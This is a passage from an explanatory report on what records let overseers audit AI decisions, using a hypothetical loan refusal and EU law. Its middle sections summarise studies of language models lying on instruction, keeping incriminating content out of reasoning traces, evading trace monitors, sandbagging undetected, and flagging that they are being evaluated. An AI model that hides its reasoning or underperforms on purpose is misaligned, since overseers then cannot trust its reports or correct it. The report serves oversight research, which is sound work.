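| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models (24 to 72 billion parameters) | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

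**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left| \, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 0] \, \right|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for applicant *x*, and *A* marks the group. If a lender refuses 30% of one group and 20% of the other, the gap is 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduce the estimate's average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduce it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduces it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

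This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. Suppose an auditor tests 50 applicants from each group of the lender just described and compares the refusal rates. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.086$$

That is almost as large as the gap itself. With 1,250 applicants from each group, it falls to about 0.017.

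**Falsified answers.** In this task the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor submits a loan application that the model would refuse, and the lender returns the model's approval of a very similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. If a detector scores two false answers at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones at 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

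Probes given only the model's predictions stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a "refuse" or "approve" contains no sign of which application it belongs to. On average across the different amounts of data and computing power, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

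These results weaken Cen and Alur's argument that outputs are certain evidence about a system, because that is true only if the auditor knows which input produced each output. An auditor who can run the model independently avoids this problem, but one who has to send each query through the developer doesn't. The experiment made detection easier in one respect, because the scores and activations that came with a false answer were genuine but belonged to the other input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking activations across many layers would be harder for a developer than flipping an answer, but they didn't test this.

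To test lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with that layer and 100 transcripts reached 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Probes with that layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

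If a developer refuses to share activations, an auditor could detect lies nearly as well with thirty times as many transcripts, provided someone can label which replies were lies. The AUROC for detecting lies from the text of replies alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, so the same access rule would leave auditors much better informed about some models than others.

Probes did far worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer under similar pressure. On the second kind, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More transcripts often worsened performance on new lies, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that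 is following an instruction to lie, so an auditor whose probe scores 0.99 on known lies could still miss a model that lies for another reason.

The study has other limits. Its classifiers had only five inputs each, far fewer than a real credit model uses. The charts behind the fairness results show the run that did best on the test data out of 64, but a real auditor would not have the correct answers needed to pick that run. An auditor with better methods might also learn more from the same access. The experiments did not test access to weights, training data, logs or traces. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not.

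### What a reasoning trace proves

The agent's stated reason for leaving out the €400 helps explain the refusal only if the trace is faithful, meaning the reasons written in it are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can test it by changing the input.

Suppose an overseer runs a loan agent on the same application 100 times, and it refuses the loan 40 times. The overseer then adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and in another 100 runs the agent refuses 60 times. The note accounts for about 20 of those refusals. If only 5 of the new reasoning traces mention the note, about 15 leave out something that affected the decision.

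OpenAI used tests of this kind in its 2025 evaluation of monitorability. It also tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace which steps a model took, or whether the model had cheated on a programming task. Longer traces generally gave the monitor more evidence. A trace can therefore be useful evidence without being a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

Korbak and colleagues similarly described reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour as promising but imperfect in their 2025 position paper, since some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak said traces are informative because models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and because they struggle to suppress information even when told to. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about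 it?* that models write out their reasoning because they can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. On a hard problem, a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step.

This argument is weaker for ordinary decisions. Working out that €950 is 38% of €2,500 takes very little computation, and an advanced model could probably do it without writing anything down. If so, the agent didn't need the trace to reach its decision, and there is less reason to think the trace contains everything that influenced it. Traces should be better evidence about a model planning a long cyberattack than about one refusing a loan.

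An overseer can partly get around this problem by using the trace to decide what to test. An auditor who reads the line about the €400 can resubmit the file with that sum counted as income. If the agent now approves the loan, its treatment of the €400 made the difference, whether or not the trace was faithful. Without the trace, the auditor might never have thought to try this.

### The dispute over Astra

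Korbak's talk also listed four threats to monitorability. Traces could drift away from readable English, developers could train on them directly, other training could change them indirectly, or models could start reasoning in activations instead of text. The last threat became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw only the reasoning traces did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion from the patient shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra, partly because its final answers mentioned the planted opinion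 more often.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its trace (traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a trace monitor caught when the model had instructions to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

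The first two rows cover harmless instructions, such as writing in lower case or avoiding certain words. But a model that can follow them might also be able to keep incriminating words out of its trace. When researchers told Astra not to think about a question, its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, but it still gave the right answer.

These figures have limits. The UK institute warned that the maths result could be inflated if the problems were in Astra's training data, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. Most of OpenAI's worst results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. In one test, however, they told Astra only that a monitor was reading its trace. Its traces became much shorter, and some of its successful attacks had no trace at all. A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its trace caught every attack.

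OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to solve a problem. The company asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly during programming work, and a monitor that saw both traces and actions always noticed. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model could still reason in its trace about the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and leave out only the parts that would give it away.

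Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to catch because the actions look the same as in an honest failure. When researchers told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of it, even with access to traces and actions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

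The public argument was mostly about what caused the decline. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a method that runs some of a model's layers more than once before the model writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reported that the method saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, replied that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress a trace, and that a larger model would also need to write less down.

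OpenAI was quite confident that architectural changes didn't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, and fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct training pressure on them. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that recurrent depth played only a small part but argues that the decline is too large to come from greater ability alone. Its author would have expected Astra to reach five to nine minutes on the maths test, far short of the 30.9 the UK institute measured. Another outside test, in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, found that when neither model used a trace, Astra could follow chains of simple sums about four times as long as Sol could, though its author added that this proves nothing by itself.

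In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave some support to both sides. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a trace, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over traces. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Developers could avoid the problem by giving up some efficiency if architecture were the main cause, but if the main cause is better pretraining, they would have to hold back the model's general ability, which they are much less likely to do.

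Nobody in the dispute denies that reasoning traces are becoming less reliable for oversight. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that reading traces had been the company's primary way of checking whether its alignment training works, and that its ability to rely on them was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki also ranked the reasons for hiding o1's traces, which OpenAI had left unranked in 2024. Protecting the traces from training pressure came first and preventing distillation second.

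Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper with Korbak and others, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Outsiders have little else to rely on. When the UK institute ran long simulated cyberattacks through the interface ordinary users get, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

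An overseer can still use traces to judge when to distrust a black-box test. Apollo, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its traces in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, Apollo thought Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. An auditor who saw only the outputs would have had less reason to doubt that the low rate would hold outside the tests.

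### Which record answers which question

| Question | Most useful record | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender refuse women more often? | A few thousand decisions | Test applications that don't resemble real ones |
| Would counting the €400 have changed the result? | Runs of the same file with and without it | A change to the model since November |
| Is 0.62 the right probability? | Scores matched with later repayments | No repayment data on people the lender refused |
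| What did the agent do on 12 November? | The log | Events that nobody set the software to record |
| Why did it leave out the €400? | The trace, followed by test runs | A plausible reason that had no effect |
| Did the auditor get the system's real answers? | Scores and internal layers | Fabricated scores and layers |
| Does the model have harmful abilities it doesn't normally show? | Weights, with permission to retrain | An ability the auditor doesn't think to look for |
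| Did the developer test the model properly? | Internal documents | Missing test results |

Overseers who request "full access" often ask for more of one record than they need and not enough of another. A supervisor comparing refusal rates needs many decisions and the group each applicant belongs to, but no traces, so the lender never has to share M. Reyes's name. An investigator handling Dana Reyes's complaint would need one log, one trace and a few test runs on the model version the lender used in November. Decisions about thousands of other people would be little help. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities needs the developer's weights and documents, and has no reason to see anyone's loan file.

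## What operators and their human reviewers see

Less information about Dana Reyes's refusal is available at each step from the developer's servers to the reviewer's screen. The developer's model produces the full reasoning trace and a probability for every token. The lender receives the answer and perhaps a summary. The reviewer, employee u-305, sees only what the lender's software displays, which could be as little as "refuse, 0.62".

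### What developers return to business customers

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide for customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, unlike the later Claude 4 models. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its hosted models and gpt-oss, which anyone can download. A user on OpenAI's developer forum quotes a technical specification with an encrypted field for reasoning and a separate plain-text field for gpt-oss, in the thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

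| Model | Reasoning the customer can read | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full text, with some passages redacted | Not needed |
| Current Claude models | A summary or nothing, depending on the settings | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A summary, on request | Yes, on request |
| gpt-oss | Full text | Not needed |

Large customers may get better access to reasoning traces. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the programmer McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool saves on the user's computer. The logs held a 600-character encrypted string and no readable text. McCanna interpreted the documentation to mean that full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so a big bank might be able to negotiate for traces that a small lender can't get.

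A customer who asks for a summary doesn't always receive one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, another forum thread, OpenAI acknowledged that its o3 model sometimes left summaries out, particularly when a request included tools. The agent that refused Reyes called two tools. OpenAI said it had improved summaries for GPT-5 models, but the UK AI Security Institute had trouble with missing summaries from GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the problem persists.

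Token probabilities are also hard to get. In 2025 Anthropic's interface didn't return them, and OpenAI's returned them for ordinary chat models but not for reasoning models. A lender without them couldn't calculate the 0.6 and would have to rely on the agent's statement that it was 90% sure.

Only the developer has the key to the encrypted copy. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer stores nothing by default. In *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a programmer on such a contract describes sending the encrypted reasoning back to OpenAI with each call. If Reyes's lender worked this way, it might hold the only copy of the trace but be unable to read it. An investigator would need both the lender's file and the developer's key, and if the lender had deleted the file, the trace would be gone.

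Zero retention protects M. Reyes because one fewer company stores the name. But it also means the developer can't check in January what the agent did in November. A lender that signs such a contract should therefore decide which records it will keep before the first application arrives.

### What changes with an open-weight model

A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware can record all prompts, full traces, token probabilities and activations, and keep the exact version it used. If Reyes complains about the refusal a year later, the lender can rerun the file on that version with the €400 counted as income. A hosted model might have changed or disappeared by then.

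But the lender has to set all this up and pay for the storage, and having the model's weights doesn't help if nobody switched on the logging. It also has to protect the stored bank statements and comments about applicants' health, which would otherwise be partly the developer's responsibility.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets a fairly loose minimum for what high-risk systems must be able to log. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers events that help identify risks and major modifications, and events that help the provider and operator monitor the system. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

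Article 12 has no such list for lenders. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, and it doesn't expressly require a credit system to log the reviewer's identity or the 38 seconds.

The instructions that come with a system should fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires enough transparency for operators to understand a system's outputs and use them properly. The full text, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. A provider could probably meet that requirement with an overall error rate and no calibration figures.

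The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that built its own agent on a rented model would probably be both provider and operator. It would write instructions for its own staff and have the log-keeping duties in both Article 19 and Article 26. The company hosting the model would be a supplier, with no duty under either article to keep logs of the lender's system.

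In the amended version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The amendment also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A lender could use the agreement to ask for traces, or to have the developer keep them for as long as the lender keeps its logs. The developer could reply that the lender can comply without traces, since Article 12 doesn't mention them.

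Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Under Article 26, as the European Commission publishes it, banks and other regulated lenders keep the logs with their financial services documentation, so banking rules may lead them to keep the logs longer. Six months is short for a loan because a borrower might default in the third year, and the lender needs the original score to check its calibration.

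None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them days before that date, according to the National Law Review.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Credit, hiring, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in service on the relevant date | When their design changes significantly |
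| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in service |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

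The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. Reyes's lender was already using its agent in November 2026, so it could remain exempt from these rules after December 2027 if it did not change the design. Under the amendment's preamble, one unit in service before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Lenders and regulators will probably argue over whether moving to the developer's next model counts as a significant change.

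### Who should produce the user logs?

Suppose a supervisor asks for everything about the decision of 12 November. The lender and the developer each hold only part of the record. The developer files its part under the identifier r-8841 and may not know who Reyes is or whether the loan went through. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an open question which company should have to provide such logs.

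There is a good case for making the operator responsible for disclosure. It made the decision, knows who Reyes is and is the company she would complain to. The developer may also have promised its business customers not to release their data, and if it keeps no data under a zero-retention agreement, it has nothing to release. But the operator is also the company that the log is most likely to embarrass, and it can't provide a reasoning trace if the developer never sent it one.

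The case for giving the developer access is strongest when the same fault affects many operators. If the agent leaves out family support at 200 lenders, each lender sees a few odd refusals, while the developer could find thousands by searching its traces. But the developer could do this only if it kept the traces and its contracts allowed the search.

Dividing the job between the operator and the developer seems better than giving it all to one of them. The operator could answer for individual decisions and hand over its log with the response identifiers, which the developer could use to find the matching prompts and traces. The developer would answer for patterns across operators. This works only if both companies keep their records for the same period. If the lender keeps its log for six months but the developer deletes its records after 30 days, the developer will have no prompts or traces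 to match the identifiers for the last five months.

### Do scores and reasoning help the reviewer?

Even if the lender received every record, giving them all to u-305 wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of a model's prediction. People who saw the model's confidence score were better at judging when to trust it, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Explanations of the prediction improved neither their judgment of when to trust the model nor their accuracy. The researchers suggested that people can correct a model only if they have information it lacks.

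Written explanations haven't done much better on similar tasks. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted income or reoffending with a model's help, and some also saw analyses written by a language model. These didn't significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on the model, whether the analyses appeared one after another or all together.

In another experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online as they made decisions about teaching. Showing the AI's written reasoning made both groups significantly more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no such effect. When participants saw only the reasoning, over-reliance was 75% in one group and 80% in the other. That difference could easily be chance, so tutoring experience did not clearly protect people from being misled by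 a plausible explanation.

The most detailed results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. A second AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 runs that reached the same verdict. On its own, this AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

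The team first used the confidence score to divide the work. People decided by majority vote on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, and the AI's verdict stood on the rest. On those 280 sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The reviewers didn't need to see the score for this to work. A lender could use scores to decide which files a reviewer should spend ten minutes on, without showing the reviewer the score.

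The team then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work and compared them with a group that saw none of it. On the 280 hard sentences, only showing the search results and quotations, without the reasoning, verdict or confidence score, significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this display were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

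This could lead a lender to choose the wrong display. Suppose its agent is right 95% of the time, and the 86%, 79.3% and 64.0% from the experiment hold there too. Suppose also that reviewers who see the agent's reasoning and verdict are right 45% of the time when the agent is wrong. Their overall accuracy is:

$$0.95 \times 86\% + 0.05 \times 45\% \approx 84\%$$

For reviewers who see only the evidence it is:

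$$0.95 \times 79.3\% + 0.05 \times 64\% \approx 79\%$$

The display with the verdict scores better on average, but reviewers using it catch fewer of the agent's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the main reason for having reviewers. A lender that judges displays by overall accuracy, or by how often reviewers agree with the agent, would choose the one with the verdict.

The benefit of evidence also faded with practice. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences. On the hard ones, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than no help. Jain and colleagues studied fact-checkers recruited online, and loan officers may behave differently. Still, a lender can't assume a display that helps new staff will keep helping them.

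### More suspicious or more discerning?

A reviewer who sees a trace might also start rejecting more of everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, uses signal detection theory to separate this from real improvement. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that an overseer rejects and *F* the share of sound ones it rejects. The function *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Then:

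$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the overseer tells wrong recommendations from sound ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the overseer needs before rejecting a recommendation, and a lower value means the overseer rejects more readily. The study tests two rival predictions, that long, careful-looking traces make errors harder to catch and that they make the overseer more suspicious of everything.

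Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of wrong refusals and 20% of sound ones without traces, and 80% and 40% with them. Sensitivity is 1.09 both times, but the criterion falls from 0.29 to −0.29. If 10 of every 100 refusals are wrong, the reviewer now catches 8 instead of 6, but overturns 36 sound refusals instead of 18. A lender that counted only the mistakes caught would think the traces had made the reviewer better at telling wrong refusals from sound ones.

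### Checking what an agent did

Agents give reviewers more to read, because a single task can involve dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people could watch the agent, read its account of each step and take over at any point. The person and agent together still got the task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

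The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification of the task. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The Reyes trace could easily have this effect. Its arithmetic is correct and it properly ignores the physiotherapy clinic, so a reviewer who reads all four lines might feel reassured and miss the €400.

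For the third study, the team built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, where *g* is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations). They were not meaningfully more accurate (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The results still give a lender reason to worry about a display that its staff like and find quick to use.

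Together, the experiments suggest showing u-305 the source material first. The screen could highlight the monthly €400 from M. Reyes in the bank statements and ask whether it counts as income, without revealing the agent's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI less blindly if they had to decide before seeing its advice. The lender should still keep the trace for later investigation, but has little reason to show it to the reviewer from the start.

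### Why an operator might prefer not to know

Under Article 26, the operator must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it will need records to show that it did so. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, guidance from a privacy professionals' association, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer was, what they had authority to decide, what should have made them intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If the lender can show that u-305 opened the bank statements and that its reviewers regularly overturn refusals, it has a decent defence.

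The same records can also support a claim against the lender. If the log shows that reviewer u-305 confirmed 300 refusals in a row at about 38 seconds each, Reyes's lawyer will argue that the review was a formality. The trace shows that the agent had the information about the €400 and left it out. A cautious lender might therefore leave prompts out of its logs, choose zero retention, never ask for summaries and delete everything after six months. Each of these steps also protects privacy, so an outsider would struggle to tell why the lender took it.

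Analysing the records also carries a risk for the lender. An operator with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. A lender that searches its traces for income the system ignored might find 500 cases and have to act on them, while a lender that never looks may not have to act, even though its applicants are just as badly off.

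Reviewers who know that the lender times their work can also make the log misleading. If they leave a file open while doing something else, the review will look careful. The lender would learn more by occasionally including a file with a known mistake and checking whether the reviewer catches it. But those results would also be recorded, and if reviewers missed most of the planted mistakes, the records would be some of the strongest evidence against the lender.

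## What users, affected people and data subjects can obtain

An operator that would rather not study its own records is unlikely to volunteer them, so Dana Reyes will have to ask. In the EU, her main tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the lender. Reyes has to find out that AI played a part in the refusal, get her data and an explanation, and then contest the result. She can fail at any of these steps.

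### Finding out about the AI

Most of the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, including the duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system. Reyes therefore probably knows that software took her application, but not that software also assessed it. Article 26 will require operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, postponed that duty for lenders to 2 December 2027.

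The GDPR already requires controllers to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data. But this duty clearly covers only decisions under Article 22, those "based solely on automated processing". The lender can reply that its employee u-305 made the decision. Whether Reyes is told about the agent may therefore depend on whether a 38-second review is enough human involvement to take the decision outside Article 22.

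### Getting the data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Reyes to a copy of her personal data, whether a person or a system made the decision. The lender normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complicated. If Reyes asks on 20 November, an answer on 20 December is on time, but a developer that deletes records after 30 days will have deleted the trace on 12 December. As soon as the request arrives, the lender would have to tell the developer to keep the trace.

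The right of access covers scores generated about a person, such as a credit score of 0.62, as well as records such as bank statements. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a credit profile that a company had generated about a customer as something she could obtain through this right.

The reasoning trace is a harder case, and two older CJEU rulings support different answers. In 2014, in a dispute over Dutch immigration files, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, because they expressed an opinion about the candidate. The line "I'll leave out the €400 because it isn't salary" resembles both, since it applies a rule to the facts and also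 assesses Reyes's finances. The exam case seems to me the closer match, but a lender could argue that the immigration case applies and hand over only the facts.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

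The CJEU widened this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. The bureau argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The Court had to determine whether a score is itself a decision, and held that it is if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

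The law firm TLT highlights two reasons for this reading. A poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and without this reading neither company would have had to give the applicant an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and the bureau would have had no duty to say.

If Reyes's lender bought the 0.62 score from a credit bureau, the ruling would probably make the bureau responsible for explaining it, because the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.60. If the lender runs the scoring program itself, the argument is about u-305.

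### How much human review is enough?

The best-known rulings on that point came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers from the UK and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It also found automated decisions in how the companies assigned rides, calculated prices and scored drivers' probability of fraud. It ordered the companies to explain the main factors and held that trade secrecy was not enough to justify refusing.

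The drivers won their case, but in October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of them and owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay. A driver without the support of a union or campaign group could hardly have got that far.

By analogy, u-305's 38 seconds look weak. The lender's log could help to prove either side's case, so Reyes should ask for it too.

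The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, avoids much of this argument for people who work through apps. It covers decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it takes, so adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a company. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

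Workers' representatives also get information about the systems and take part in a regular evaluation of the systems' effects. They can bring in an expert, and the platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. A driver sees only their own ratings and rides, but a representative who compares 500 drivers might notice that the software gives fewer rides to people who turn down late shifts. Loan applicants have no equivalent body with a right to see how a lender treats all of them.

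### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain facts about CK "equal weighting" and sent a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

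The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK a proper explanation, and in October 2019 a court agreed that CK was entitled to one. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, then declared that the company had done enough, although it had sent nothing more. A second court appointed an expert, who proposed that the company disclose the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check these disclosures.

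The CJEU gave CK less than this, but more than the company had offered. A controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a form the person can understand, however complex the processing is. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

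The word "actually" matters for systems like the lender's agent because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of any refusal, including reasons that had no effect on it. If the lender asks the model afterwards why it refused Reyes and forwards the answer, the lender hasn't shown that the answer describes the procedure applied on 12 November. Rerunning the file with one figure changed would be better evidence.

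A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would expose a business secret. In Reyes's case, a judge might read the lender's full policy while she gets a summary. She would have to trust the judge to notice any errors in the summary, which is better than trusting the lender.

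The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in CK's favour, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract for that long.

### The AI Act's new right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, would help Reyes with the problem of u-305. It covers decisions that an operator makes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, so it still applies when a human reviews the case. The operator must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it mostly fills gaps in the GDPR.

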